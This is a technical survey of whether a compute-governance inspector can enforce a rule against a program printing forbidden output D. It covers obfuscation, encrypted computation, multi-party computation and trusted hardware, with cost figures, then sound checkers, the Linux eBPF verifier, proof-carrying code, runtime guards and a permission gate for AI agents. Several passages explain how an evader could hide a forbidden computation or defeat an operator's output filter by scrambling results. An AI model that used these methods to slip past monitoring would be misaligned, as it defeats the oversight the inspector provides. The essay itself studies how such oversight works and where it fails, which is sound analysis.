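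Researchers then tried to use fewer multiplications. Starting in 2016, Huijia Lin found a construction that multiplies at most 30 disguised values together, and eventually one that multiplies at most three. Cryptographers trust pairings on elliptic curves, which can multiply two such values and have existed for decades. Aayush Jain, Lin and Sahai reduced the number to two in a paper they posted in 2020 and published in 2021.

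Their construction is secure if four assumptions hold. The first concerns pairings, the second is learning with errors, and the third is a variant of learning with errors in which only a few of the equations are wrong, but by arbitrary amounts. The fourth is that there exists a very simple random-number generator in which each output bit depends on a fixed number of input bits. Cryptographers had studied all four for other purposes, which is why most now believe that iO exists. In 2022 the same three researchers showed that iO can be built without assuming learning with errors.

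A large quantum computer would break the assumption about pairings, and so break the construction. An inspector who kept a copy of a scrambled program might then uncover its secrets years later. Several groups have been trying to build iO from lattices, the kind of mathematics behind learning with errors, to avoid this risk and in the hope of greater speed.

*Diamond iO* (Suegami, Bottazzi and Park, 2025) presents one of these constructions. Most constructions of iO start from functional encryption, in which a key reveals one chosen function of the encrypted data and nothing else. They then have to run one encryption inside another for each bit of the input, which is extremely slow. Diamond iO replaces these nested encryptions with matrix multiplications. The scrambled program contains two matrices for each input bit, and whoever runs it uses each bit to pick one of its two matrices, then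 multiplies the chosen matrices in order.

The difficulty is making the result depend on the input safely. In the workshop slides *Talk about Diamond iO at the Obfuscation workshop (2025)*, Suegami explains why two simple approaches fail. If every input has its own public matrix, the scrambled program grows exponentially with the length of the input. If all inputs share one matrix and one secret, an attacker can run the program on two inputs and subtract the results, which cancels the part that protects the secret. Diamond iO keeps the shared matrix but gives each input its own secret, a product of hidden matrices that the input bits select.

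Proving this secure requires assumptions beyond learning with errors. One is evasive learning with errors, roughly the assumption that the extra hints published to make the multiplications work are useless for anything else. Several versions of it have turned out to be false. Zero Knowledge, a podcast on cryptography, lists four papers with attacks or counterexamples. Suegami argues that rounding off some of the results, or requiring the author to build one component honestly, would stop the attacks known in mid-2025. Another assumption, all-product learning with errors, is the team's own, so few outsiders have had time to attack it. These problems give some reason to doubt that a program scrambled in this way will stay secret.

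### Programs with inputs of any length

The constructions above obfuscate circuits, whose inputs have a fixed length. Security proofs for applications of iO often go through the possible inputs one at a time, and each step slightly weakens the security guarantee. An n-bit input requires 2^n steps, so longer inputs need larger parameters, and no choice of parameters is large enough if inputs can have any length.

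In 2022, Abhishek Jain and Zhengzhong Jin found a way round this for programs that can be proved equivalent in Cook's theory PV, a logical system that permits only reasoning about fast computations. The scrambled versions of two such programs are indistinguishable for inputs of any length. Their method needed iO for circuits that resists even attackers with far more than the usual amount of time. *How to use Polynomially-Hard iO* (Dujmovic, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) gets the same result from ordinary iO and other standard assumptions, by changing a scrambled function on all of its inputs at once instead of input by input as earlier proofs did.

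The proof requirement can matter. Consider a program that prints D if the length of its input string is an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and prints 0 otherwise. If Goldbach's conjecture is true, this program computes the same function as one that always prints 0. Nobody has proved the conjecture, so the guarantee for inputs of any length does not currently cover the pair. For strings of up to a million characters, it is easy to check that the two programs agree, and the guarantee for circuits applies.

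### What iO costs today

| Program | Time | Size of the scrambled program |
|---|---|---|
| Checks whether 32 input bits are all 1 (built in 2017, with a modest level of security) | 23.5 minutes to scramble, 0.077 seconds per run | 11.6 GB |
| The standard AES cipher (an estimate) | About 272 years per run | 18 million GB |
| A 4-bit circuit (Machina iO) | More than 6 hours to scramble | 50 GB |

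The last row comes from *The First Steps Toward Practical iO?*, Zero Knowledge's newsletter about its episode with the Diamond iO team. The team's project, Machina iO, belongs to PSE, a group within the Ethereum Foundation, which supports the Ethereum blockchain. Everything on that blockchain is public by default. In *Scalable Private World Computer via Root iO*, Suegami and Bottazzi (2025) aim to let it process private data from many users.

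A function of 4 bits has only 16 possible inputs. Anyone could run the 50 GB program 16 times and write down everything it does, so at this size there is nothing for iO to protect. The 2025 software was also incomplete. According to Suegami, it could carry out only part of the necessary arithmetic, it encrypted a key built into the program but not the program itself, and one component could not be proved secure. The parameters might also have been too optimistic. The step that feeds in the input bits, the team's main invention, worked as designed.

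That step is no longer the obstacle. In the 2026 version of their paper, Suegami and colleagues estimate that it is now at least 2^118 times faster than the nested encryptions it replaces and takes less than 10^-31 percent of a run's time. That percentage is so small partly because the whole run is so long. Even if the step took only a billionth of a second, the run would take more than 10^24 seconds, or about 30 million billion years. Nearly all of that time goes into decryption, which the team has not yet sped up.

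The project's next goal is a program with 64 input bits, too many for anyone to write out the table of its outputs. PSE's roadmap, *Machina iO*, scheduled this for the third quarter of 2026 and listed it as 10% complete. A preview version of the roadmap lists it as 20% complete, and in that version PSE would also accept an estimate of the hardware and time such a program would need. According to the preview, the team had not yet implemented noise refreshing. Lattice methods add small errors that grow with each multiplication, and refreshing keeps them small enough for longer inputs. No 64-bit result appears to have been released by early October 2026.

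Even a working 64-bit obfuscator could not handle G, which takes a 128-bit password. A shorter password could still be slow to guess if the obfuscated program ran slowly. If each run took one second, trying all 64-bit passwords on a million machines would take almost 600,000 years. For now, an evader can hide D much more easily by encrypting it with the password. This takes a fraction of a second on any laptop, and the inspector learns only that the program contains something encrypted.

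## What can computation on encrypted data hide, and at what cost?

Fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) lets an operator compute on data without decrypting it, so it can hide a customer's inputs and results, which obfuscation leaves exposed. Ronald Rivest, Leonard Adleman and Michael Dertouzos suggested in 1978 that such encryption might be possible, and Craig Gentry published the first working scheme in 2009. FHE is still very slow. In one of the fastest recent measurements, encrypting the prompt of a small language model made the computation about 3,000 times slower.

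### A scheme small enough to work by hand

The easiest scheme to follow uses only whole numbers. van Dijk, Gentry and colleagues (2009) described it in *Fully Homomorphic Encryption over the Integers*. The secret key is an odd number p. To encrypt a bit m, which is 0 or 1, the customer picks a large random number q and a small random number r, and computes

c = pq + 2r + m.

To decrypt c, the customer divides it by p. The remainder is odd if the bit was 1 and even if it was 0.

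Suppose p is 101. With q = 7 and r = 3, the bit 1 becomes 707 + 6 + 1 = 714. With q = 5 and r = 2, the same bit becomes 505 + 4 + 1 = 510. An operator who does not know p can add the two numbers to get 1,224 and multiply them to get 364,140. When the customer divides by 101, the sum leaves a remainder of 12, which is even and decrypts to 0, and the product leaves 35, which is odd and decrypts to 1. In binary, 1 + 1 is 10, so the product gives the first digit and the sum gives the second. The operator computed both without learning the inputs or the answer.

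Adding two ciphertexts gives an encryption of the exclusive-or of their bits (1 if the bits differ), and multiplying them gives an encryption of the AND. Adding 1 to a ciphertext flips its bit. These operations can build any circuit, so an operator could add 21 and 30 by running the about forty gates of an eight-bit adder on sixteen encrypted bits.

The small number r protects the key. Without it, every encryption of 0 would be an exact multiple of p, and anyone who saw 707 and 505 could find their greatest common divisor, 101. With r, an attacker sees only numbers close to multiples of p. Recovering p from those is the approximate-gcd problem, which nobody knows how to solve quickly when the numbers are long enough. An attacker could find a key as small as 101 by trying every possible key, so real keys and ciphertexts have to be far longer.

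### Noise and bootstrapping

A ciphertext's noise is its remainder after division by p. The noise was 7 and 5 in the two original ciphertexts, 12 in their sum and 35 in their product. Decryption works only while the noise stays below p. If the operator multiplies 364,140 by 510 once more, the result should decrypt to 1, because 1 × 1 × 1 = 1. But the noise is 35 × 5 = 175, which is more than 101, so dividing by 101 leaves a remainder of 74 and the customer reads 0.

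A longer key postpones the problem but doesn't remove it. In this scheme, each layer of multiplications roughly doubles the number of digits in the noise, so ten layers multiply that number by about a thousand. Later schemes slow this growth a great deal, but each ciphertext still allows only a limited number of multiplications in a row.

Gentry's solution was to have the operator refresh the ciphertext without decrypting it, which cryptographers call bootstrapping.

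1. The customer encrypts the secret key itself and gives the result to the operator.
2. When a ciphertext becomes too noisy, the operator treats decryption as one more circuit and runs it on that ciphertext, using the encrypted key.
3. The output is a new encryption of the same bit. Its noise comes only from running the decryption circuit, so the old noise is gone.

This works only if the scheme can run its own decryption circuit, plus at least one more gate, before the noise grows too large. Gentry had to simplify decryption to meet this condition. Bootstrapping also relies on the assumption that an encryption of the key under itself reveals nothing. Most cryptographers believe this, but nobody has derived it from the schemes' other assumptions.

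One refresh took 30 minutes in an implementation that Gentry and Shai Halevi published in 2011. Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues (2025) cut this to 7.5 milliseconds with *Cerium*, software that runs FHE on several graphics processors (GPUs). They used eight Nvidia B200s and a newer scheme called CKKS, which computes with approximate decimal numbers and can pack about 32,000 of them into one ciphertext.

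### What the operator still learns

The operator has to know the circuit to run it. If a customer runs G under FHE, the operator can read the circuit and suspect that it breaks the rule, but can't see the password or tell whether it was correct.

An operator also cannot act on the result of an encrypted test. An instruction such as "if b is 1, output x, otherwise output y" becomes b·x + (1 − b)·y, so the operator computes both x and y every time. Loops have to run for a fixed number of rounds. An encrypted version of C, the program that searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, would run all its rounds even if it found one in the first second. Every run of an encrypted program therefore takes as long as the worst case, but the running time reveals nothing about the data.

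Computation on encrypted data still reveals how big the job is. In *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) encrypt a user's prompts but treat the prompt's length, the running time, and the model's design and weights as public. Jayashankar and colleagues add the number of words or word pieces the model generates. The operator also knows who is paying, how much data moves in and out, and how much electricity the job uses.

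An operator can usually tell that a job is encrypted, because multiplying and refreshing ciphertexts requires special keys from the customer. These keys typically take up 10 to 50 GB in machine-learning jobs, according to Jayashankar and colleagues.

### Hiding the program as well

A customer can hide the program by treating it as data. A universal circuit takes a description of another circuit and an input, and outputs what that circuit would output on that input. The customer encrypts both the description and the input, and the operator runs the same universal circuit for every customer.

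Four bits specify any gate with two inputs, one for the output of each combination of inputs. AND is 0001 and exclusive-or is 0110. Each general-purpose gate in a universal circuit uses its two inputs to select one of four such bits, so if the customer encrypts those bits, the operator can't tell which function the gate computes. The circuit also needs switches between the gates, with encrypted settings, to hide how the gates are connected.

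The switches account for most of the universal circuit's gates. Leslie Valiant showed in 1976 that a universal circuit for circuits of s gates needs only on the order of s × log s gates. A construction that Hanlin Liu, Yu Yu and colleagues published in 2021 needs about 3 × s × log₂ s AND gates, which is about 60 million for a program of a million gates and 90 billion for a program of a billion gates. Encryption adds a further slowdown. The operator learns only the lengths of the input and output and an upper limit on the program's size, and the customer can raise all three with padding.

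A more direct way to hide a neural network is to reveal its design but encrypt its weights. The operator would then know, for example, that the job is a language model with 32 layers, but not what the model was trained to do. The measurements of language models below do not cover this case. In every measured system whose design is clear on this point, the operator holds the weights unencrypted, and only the user's text is secret.

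Encrypting the weights would take far more computing resources, including memory. The weights of Llama-3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model that Meta released in 2024, fill about 16 GB in an ordinary format. Jayashankar and colleagues found that converting them to a form that can be multiplied with ciphertexts expanded them to 112 TB, which they reduced to 982 GB by exploiting repeated patterns. Encrypted weights would look random, so they would have no such patterns, and a ciphertext is twice the size of the unencrypted form. With the same layout, the encrypted weights would need over 200 TB.

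### Reading the results

Under FHE, an inspector who tries to enforce the rule by reading outputs and withholding D sees only numbers like 364,140.

The operator can still filter outputs without seeing them. For example, it could add gates that compute an encrypted bit e, which is 1 if the output equals D, and then multiply every output bit by 1 − e. The customer would receive zeros instead of D, and the operator would not know whether the filter had been triggered. But the customer can defeat the filter by having the program scramble D before printing it, then unscrambling it at home. An operator who could read the program might notice the scrambling, but encrypting the program too would hide it.

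Inspectors who want to see the content therefore have to go to the key-holder, the party able to decrypt it, instead of the data centre. The key-holder needs only a small computer, which may be in another country, and can refuse to cooperate unless the law can compel them. FHE also doesn't prove to the key-holder that the operator ran the right computation, so the operator has to provide a separate kind of proof for that.

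### Splitting a computation among several parties

Secure multi-party computation divides the data among several computers so that none of them can read it alone. Suppose a customer wants two servers to add 21 and 30, keeping only the last two digits of every sum. The customer splits 21 into 64 and 57, which add up to 121, and splits 30 into 85 and 45, which add up to 130. The first server receives 64 and 85, and the second receives 57 and 45. Each number on its own looks random. The first server adds its numbers to get 49, the second gets 2, and the customer adds these to get 51.

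Multiplication is harder, because the servers have to communicate. To multiply two secrets x and y, they can use random numbers a and b, and the product ab, which someone has split between them in advance. They reveal x − a and y − b to each other, which look random because a and b are. Since

xy = (x − a)(y − b) + (x − a)b + (y − b)a + ab,

each server can then compute its own share of xy. A language model needs billions of multiplications, so the servers have to exchange a great deal of data, though they can send it in batches.

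The method protects the data only if the servers don't pool their shares. An inspector who can compel both servers to hand over their shares can read all the data without the customer's help. If the customer runs one of the servers, the inspector needs the customer's share.

Jayashankar and colleagues compare their work with BOLT, which combines multi-party computation with homomorphic encryption. Even on a local network, BOLT took 91 seconds to process 128 tokens (words or pieces of words) with BERT-Base, a small language model from 2018. The same job took them 0.5 seconds on an ordinary processor without protection, so BOLT was about 180 times slower, if the machines were comparable. It was more than 10,000 times slower than an unprotected GPU. Jayashankar and colleagues ran the job under FHE in 8.8 seconds on eight B200s. PUMA, another of the systems that Fan and colleagues review, can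 run a model almost as large as Llama-3-8B, but takes about five minutes per token.

### Hardware that shields a job from its host

Trusted execution environments rely on the chip rather than mathematics. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) describes how they work. The chip encrypts a job's memory with a key that no software can read, and decrypts it only inside the processor. When the job starts, the chip hashes the loaded software and signs a report containing the hash with a secret key built into the chip. The customer checks this report before sending any data. The operator still assigns the job its memory, storage and network connections, but sees only encrypted contents.

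The computation runs on unencrypted data inside the processor, so it runs at almost full speed. Jianwei Zhu, Hang Yin and colleagues measured language models on an Nvidia H100 in 2024 and found that this protection slowed most queries by less than 7%, and that nearly all of the delay came from moving encrypted data between chips. Apple, Google and WhatsApp have built AI services on such hardware, according to Gloria Z.

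The protection is weaker than that of FHE. The operator can still see which parts of memory the job uses, how long it takes and how much data it sends, and can sometimes work out secrets from these. The Spectre and Foreshadow attacks made processors expose protected memory to other software on the same machine. The operator also physically has the machine, so it may be able to intercept signals between the processor and its memory. Most cloud companies have little reason to make that effort to get a customer's data, but a government might.

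Customers must also trust the chip maker, such as Intel, AMD or Nvidia, which issues the certificates behind the signed reports. Anyone who gained control of a maker's signing keys could produce a valid report for software that never ran on a protected chip, and so trick a customer into sending data to a machine that can read it. FHE avoids this risk because its security rests on the difficulty of mathematical problems related to learning with errors.

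| Method | What the customer relies on | Measured slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| FHE | Hard mathematical problems | About 3,000 to 12,000 times, for a prompt to Llama-3-8B |
| Multi-party computation | Servers that don't pool their data | About 180 times with BOLT, against an ordinary processor |
| Trusted hardware | The chip maker, and an operator who doesn't tamper with the chip | Usually less than 7% |

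A customer who wants privacy from a cloud company will usually choose trusted hardware, because it adds so little overhead. FHE appeals mainly to customers who also have reason to distrust the chip maker, or whose cloud operator might attack the hardware.

### What encrypted language models cost

Most recent work on FHE for language models uses Llama models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The model first processes the whole prompt, then generates its answer one token at a time. Researchers usually encrypt 128 tokens of the prompt, about a hundred words.

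*TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) automatically works out how to divide an encrypted job among GPUs, and it reports the fastest times for the first stage on a single chip. For the second stage, *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026) reuses encrypted results from earlier tokens instead of recomputing them. *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) handles both stages for inputs of up to 4,096 tokens, of which only the last 128 are encrypted.

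| Work | Task | Hardware | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| You and colleagues | Llama-3-8B, 128-token prompt | One H100 | 94.5 s |
| You and colleagues | Same | Eight H100s | 25.3 s |
| Jayashankar and colleagues | Same | One B200 | 241 s |
| Jayashankar and colleagues | Same | Eight B200s | 43 s |
| Fan and colleagues | Same | One H100 | 366.4 s |
| Yu and colleagues | Llama-3-8B, each token of the answer | GPU | Under 100 s |
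| Park and colleagues | Llama-2-7B, long prompt | Eight RTX 4090s | 85 s |
| Park and colleagues | Llama-2-7B, each token of the answer | Eight RTX 4090s | 33 s |

At 33 seconds per token, a 400-token answer (roughly 300 words) would take about three hours and 40 minutes on eight graphics cards.

Without encryption, Jayashankar and colleagues processed the 128-token prompt in 0.03 seconds on one H100 and 0.02 seconds on one B200. Encryption therefore made their system about 12,000 times slower on either chip. The 94.5 seconds reported by You and colleagues is about 3,150 times the unencrypted H100 time. These slowdowns agree with an IEEE Spectrum estimate, quoted in Slashdot's *Intel Demos Chip To Compute With Encrypted Data*, that FHE makes computation thousands to tens of thousands of times slower on current processors.

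These ratios probably understate the difference in cost. Commercial services process many customers' requests on one chip at once, which makes each request much cheaper, and Jayashankar and colleagues leave doing this with encrypted requests to future work. Using more chips saves time but not money. Eight H100s finish the prompt in 25.3 seconds but use 202 chip-seconds, more than twice what one chip uses.

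Bootstrapping accounts for a large part of the slowdown. Processing the prompt requires 5,890 refreshes, which would take 85 of the 241 seconds at the 14.5 milliseconds per refresh that Jayashankar and colleagues measured on a B200. Much of the rest is spent on arithmetic with the weights and on moving them into the chip's memory.

The answers are also slightly approximate. CKKS can only add, multiply and shift numbers, so researchers replace functions such as division and square roots with polynomials that approximate them over an expected range of inputs. When Fan and colleagues tested their polynomials without encryption, a standard measure of how badly the model predicts text rose only from 12.67 to 12.79. Their paper leaves the figure for the encrypted model blank, so this test doesn't show how much error encryption adds. They also note that inputs may fall outside the expected range,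 where a polynomial can be badly wrong.

### Special chips

Several groups have designed chips specifically for FHE. Intel claims that its Heracles chip is between 1,074 and 5,547 times faster than a 24-core Xeon processor on seven basic FHE operations, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel's Heracles chip computes fully-encrypted data without decrypting it*. The speedup over the times in the table would be smaller, because those come from GPUs, which are already much faster than an ordinary processor at this work. Heracles also has only 48 GB of memory, about a twentieth of what the compressed weights of Llama-3-8B need, and Tom's Hardware reports no result for a language model.

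Jayashankar and colleagues compared eight B200 GPUs with published designs for specialized chips. The fastest design was 4.4 times faster than the GPUs on average, and another was barely faster. The designs' speeds come from simulations. Jayashankar and colleagues also argue that these designs could not run Llama-3-8B because they cannot load data from outside their own memory while computing.

### Training under encryption

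No one appears to have trained a large model under encryption. *ReBoot* (2025) showed how to train neural networks with several layers under CKKS without help from the key-holder during the run. *GPU-Accelerated Non-Interactive Encrypted Neural Network Training with Batched Diagonal Packing* (2026) reports encrypted runs of 100 updates that were about 49 times faster on a GPU than on a CPU. Both versions were encrypted, so this figure doesn't measure how much encryption slows training. A large language model usually needs hundreds of thousands of updates, each on far more data.

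Training on encrypted data is also harder than answering an encrypted prompt. Training encrypts the model's weights, so the operator can no longer compress the weights or compute with them unencrypted. The slowdown for training a large model would therefore probably be worse than the factor of 3,150 measured for a prompt.

### How far the slowdown has to fall

If encryption slows computation by a factor of 3,150, a job that costs $1 million unencrypted would cost about $3 billion, and a training run that takes ten days would take about 86 years on the same chips.

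How much faster FHE must become relative to ordinary computing depends on what the customer will pay for secrecy. It must become 315 times faster if the customer accepts ten times the normal cost, about 1,600 times faster if encryption may only double the cost, and about 2,900 times faster to match trusted hardware, which adds 7%. Faster GPUs alone don't help, because they also speed up the unencrypted job.

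On one H100, the time to process a prompt fell from 370 seconds in the work of Jayashankar and colleagues to 94.5 seconds in that of You and colleagues, a factor of almost four. Four more improvements of that size would bring the time close to ten times normal, and between five and six would bring it to twice normal. But when You and colleagues ran the earlier team's method on one H100, each layer took the same 10.6 seconds as before. Most of the gain must therefore have come from the mathematical method, which they adapted from Park and colleagues, and nobody can plan when the next such idea will come. The best of the simulated chips would provide about one more improvement of the same size.

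Small computations are already cheap to run under FHE. You et al. ran BERT-Base under FHE in 15 seconds on one H100, which would cost less than a cent if the chip rents for $2 an hour. At the same rental price, a computation that takes one second unencrypted would take 52 minutes and cost $1.75 if FHE slowed it by a factor of 3,150. FHE therefore cannot yet hide the training of a large AI model at a reasonable price, but it can hide the data in a small forbidden calculation from the operator for a few dollars.

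## Can a regime simply refuse programs it cannot verify?

Yes, and some widely used computer systems already do. Rice's theorem rules out a procedure that judges every program correctly, but a regime can refuse any program that nobody has shown to comply. It can also let a doubtful program run under a guard that blocks forbidden actions. Either way, the inspector never has to settle the hard cases, but the regime refuses some harmless programs, and their programmers have to do more work.

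### Checkers that err on one side

A sound checker never approves a program that breaks the rule, but it may reject programs that comply. The usual way to build one is to replace the rule with a stricter rule that is decidable. *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) uses the example of a rule that a program must eventually stop. A checker can enforce this rule by accepting only programs that stop within 100 steps, but it will then reject a program that stops at step 101, even though that program obeys the original rule.

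Most practical checkers read the program instead of running it. They keep a rough description of the values each variable could hold and update it line by line. Suppose a program reads a number x between 0 and 255, sets y to the remainder when x is divided by 16, and looks up entry y in a table whose entries are numbered 0 to 15. The checker calculates that y must lie between 0 and 15, so the lookup always stays inside the table. One pass covers all 256 inputs, and it would cover 2^64 inputs without more computation.

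Rough descriptions lose information, which leads to false refusals. Suppose a program squares a whole number, divides the square by 4, and prints D if the remainder is 2. It never prints D, because the square of an even number leaves a remainder of 0 and the square of an odd number leaves 1. A checker that tracks only ranges can establish only that the remainder is between 0 and 3, so it cannot rule out 2 and has to refuse the program. Adding a rule about squares to the checker would let this program pass, but every sound checker for the rule against printing D leaves infinitely many compliant programs unapproved.

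### The checker inside Linux

Linux, the operating system on most servers, has had a checker of this kind since 2014. Its eBPF feature lets people load small programs into the kernel, the core of the system, which has full control of the machine. Companies use these programs to filter network traffic and measure performance. A mistake in one could crash the machine, so a part of the kernel called the verifier examines each program before the kernel runs it.

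The verifier explores every path through the program, one instruction at a time, as *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections* (2026) explains. It has to establish that the program uses each value safely, for example that a pointer into a network packet stays within the packet. It also refuses programs that read a variable before setting it or that might run forever. These rules protect the kernel from accidents and break-ins, but they don't cover the program's purpose, so a program that spies on the machine's users can pass.

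Following every path takes a lot of computation, because each "if" can double the number of paths, and 20 in a row can produce about a million. The verifier stops following a path when it reaches a state it has already found safe, but it rejects the program if it has analysed a million instructions without finishing.

This limit forces developers to rewrite safe programs. *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex* (2025) analysed 72 changes that developers of three popular eBPF projects had made to get their programs past the verifier. The original program was safe in every case. The most common change, made 27 times, was to split a large program into smaller ones. The developers of another program, BMC, had to split it into seven pieces that call one another. Nine of the 72 changes worked around bugs in the verifier.

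The verifier's verdict depends on the text of a program as well as on what it does. One correct program in *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap* adds 1 to the number of the queue on which a packet arrived and returns the last binary digit of the result. If the programmer turns off the compiler's optimisations, the verifier loses track of a memory address in the compiled instructions, treats it as an ordinary number and rejects the program. The error message names the instruction where the check failed, which can come well after the one where the verifier lost track, so the programmer has to work backwards.

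A verifier refuses fewer safe programs when it describes their values more precisely. The eBPF verifier describes a number in two ways, by the range it lies in and by which of its binary digits are known. If the range on some path is 1 to 7 and the last three binary digits are all 0, no number fits both descriptions, so the program can never take that path. *Detecting Empty Abstractions and Pruning Dead Paths in the Linux eBPF Verifier* (2026) adds a quick test for such contradictions. The standard verifier refused five safe programs because of unsafe instructions on paths that could never run, and the modified one accepted all five. On 5,563 existing test cases the two verifiers gave the same verdicts, and both refused all 1,514 of these programs that a verifier ought to refuse.

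A checker is only sound if its own code is correct, and the eBPF verifier has more than 20,000 lines. In 2020 the security researcher Manfred Paul exploited a bug in it at the hacking contest Pwn2Own. The verifier miscalculated the range of a value after certain 32-bit operations, so it approved a program that could read and write kernel memory outside its permitted bounds. An ordinary user could run this program to take full control of the machine. Several major Linux distributions have since stopped ordinary users from loading eBPF programs by default, so they now rely on restricting who can load a program as well as on checking it.

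### Programs that carry their own proof

The eBPF verifier has to work out for itself why a program is safe. George Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997) proposes that the program's author do that work instead. The host (whoever will run the program) publishes a safety policy, and the author sends the program with a formal proof that it obeys the policy. A formal proof spells out every step, so a simple program can check it mechanically. The host does not need to trust the author or consult anyone else.

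In outline, it works like this:

1. The host's software goes through the submitted program and derives a logical statement that is true only if the program obeys the policy.
2. The author's proof has to be a proof of exactly that statement.
3. The host checks the proof step by step, and runs the program only if every step is valid.

If someone alters the program in transit, the host derives a different statement, and either the old proof no longer fits or the altered program also obeys the policy. The host has to trust only the software for steps 1 and 3, which can be much smaller than a verifier that has to find a proof itself.

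With certificates of this kind, whoever submits a program must prove that it never prints D. The regime refuses C, the program that prints D if it finds a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, until someone submits it with a proof of the conjecture. No one can supply a proof for G, the program that prints D for anyone with the right password, because the claim that G never prints D is false. Hiding G inside a harmless program with the strongest obfuscation doesn't change this.

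The regime would also refuse the version of G that stores 256 random bits, even though that version almost certainly never prints D. Its author would have to prove that no 128-bit input hashes to those bits, and nobody knows a practical way to do that. The inspector still can't tell the two versions apart, but doesn't need to, because the regime refuses both.

Some compliant programs have no certificate that an inspector could check. If every program that never prints D had a proof of this, an inspector could eventually confirm any compliant program by listing all possible proofs in order of length and checking each one. That is impossible because "never prints D" is not recognisable. Programs with fixed-length inputs and a time limit always have a proof, since the program's author can list what it does on every input, but for 128-bit inputs that list is far too long to write. If every such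 program had a short proof, NP would equal coNP, the class of problems where every *no* answer has evidence that can be checked quickly. Most theorists doubt that the two classes are equal.

According to Schneider's 2000 paper on the rules that guards can enforce, programmers originally had to write the proofs for proof-carrying code by hand, but for some policies a compiler can produce them from programs in suitable languages. This works for general rules about memory and data types, but not for a rule that depends on the meaning of a program's output.

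### Guarding a program while it runs

A regime can also let C run and put a guard between C and the outside world. The guard compares everything C prints with D and passes it on unless it matches. It blocks output only if C finds its counterexample. Nobody has to know in advance whether C will find one, because the guard checks only output that C has already produced.

The guard needs some memory if the program prints one character at a time. Suppose D were "ABC". The guard would record how much of D the latest characters match, and block a C that comes right after AB. By then, two thirds of D would already be out, which might be enough to be useful if D were a recipe. The guard would do better to hold back the A and the B until a later character rules out a match.

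Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) shows that a guard that only watches a program's steps, and stops the program when the next step would break a rule, can enforce only rules that meet three conditions.

- It judges each run on its own, without comparing it with other possible runs.
- Once a partial run has broken the rule, nothing that happens later can put it right.
- Any run that breaks the rule does so after finitely many steps.

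Rules like this, which require that a particular bad thing never happens, are called safety properties. "Never print D" is one. Another of Schneider's examples is "never send a message after reading a file", which a guard can enforce by recording only whether the program has read a file yet.

A guard that watches a program as it runs can't enforce two kinds of rule. The first limits what outsiders can infer. To tell whether a message gives away a secret, you have to know what the program would have sent if the secret had been different, and a single run doesn't show that. The second imposes a duty without a deadline. A guard can stop a seller who has taken a customer's money from doing anything except delivering the goods, but it can't make the seller deliver.

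A duty with a deadline is a safety property, but a guard still may not be able to enforce it. Schneider's example is a rule that nobody may have to wait more than a certain number of seconds for a shared resource. Even if the guard stops the program, time keeps passing and the deadline can still be missed. If the rule counts the program's steps instead of seconds, stopping the program is enough. Basin et al. (2012) refined the theory by separating the actions a guard can prevent from those it can only observe, such as the passing of time.

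The guard must also monitor every relevant action and be protected from tampering by the program. Operating systems meet both requirements for files, because a program can open a file only through the kernel, which checks its permission first. Such guards add little overhead, since they act only when the program makes a request. A guard that had to inspect every instruction would be very slow.

### Acting in time

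Hamlen and colleagues showed that if a computer can decide whether each partial run breaks a rule, the rules that meet Schneider's conditions are exactly those whose violations some procedure can confirm. "Never outputs D" is such a rule, although no procedure can confirm that an arbitrary program complies with it. The rules that guards might be able to enforce therefore include all the decidable ones and many undecidable ones.

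This is only an upper limit, because a guard may notice a violation too late. Suppose a service lends a resource, such as a block of memory, to one program at a time. When a program announces that it has finished with the resource, the service lends it to another program. The rule is that no program may use the resource after announcing that it has finished. If the guard cannot block the use itself, it has to act at the announcement, when it would have to know whether the program will ever use the resource again, which is a halting problem. Waiting for the violation is easy but useless, because by then two programs hold the resource at once.

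### Rewriting the program

The host can also build the guard into the program itself. A rewriter turns any program into one that always obeys the rule. If the original already obeyed the rule, the new program has to behave the same way.

A rewriter for the rule about D would add a comparison with D before every printing instruction in C. The rewritten program never prints D, and it is equivalent to C if and only if C never prints D. Nobody knows whether C prints D, but the rewriter doesn't need to find out. Hamlen and colleagues proved that rewriting can enforce more than checking only if no procedure can always tell whether a program and its rewritten version are equivalent. Such a procedure would also settle whether the original program obeyed the rule, so a checker could enforce the same rule.

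Rewriting a program can enforce some rules that no guard watching it run can. For example, suppose a folder contains a file whose existence must stay secret from untrusted programs. A program obeys the rule if it behaves exactly as it would if the file weren't there. Checking this means comparing two runs that may both go on forever, so a guard can't do it. A rewriter can change the instruction that lists the folder so that it leaves out the secret file. Programs that would have ignored the file behave as before, and the others can no longer react to it.

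Rewriting has limits too. For example, no rewriter can make every program stop on at least one input while changing the behaviour only of programs that never stop on any input. Suppose one could. For any program p, let q be a program that takes a number n and an input, runs p on that input for n steps, stops if p has stopped by then, and otherwise loops forever. The rewritten q must stop for some n and input, and a search will find them. If p stops on that input within n steps, p stops on at least one input. If it doesn't, the rewriter has changed what q does, so the original q never stops, which means p never stops on any input. The rewriter would therefore let us decide, for every program, whether it stops on at least one input, which is impossible by Rice's theorem.

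| Rule | Checker before the run | Guard during the run | Rewriter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop within 100 steps | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Never print D | No | Yes | Yes |
| Behave as if the secret file weren't there | No | No | Yes |
| Stop on at least one input | No | No | No |

"Yes" here means the method prevents every violation without interfering with any compliant program. A sound checker can still prevent every violation of the second rule, but it will also refuse some compliant programs.

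The host has to trust the rewriter, which may be a large piece of software. Hamlen's dissertation presents one for Microsoft's .NET platform that also produces a formal proof that the rewritten code obeys the policy. The host checks this proof, as in Necula's scheme, so a mistake in the rewriter may cause a program to be rejected, but it won't cause the host to accept an unsafe one.

### Separating computation from its effects

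McCann (2026), in *The Two Boundaries*, applies the same idea to AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by using software tools. He works for a company called Mashin and has implemented the design the paper describes. Programs may perform any computation, but they have no instructions for acting on the world and can only issue requests, such as "send this email". A single gate checks whether the program has permission for each request, then carries it out or refuses. McCann argues that Rice's theorem is no obstacle because the gate checks the request instead of the program that made it.

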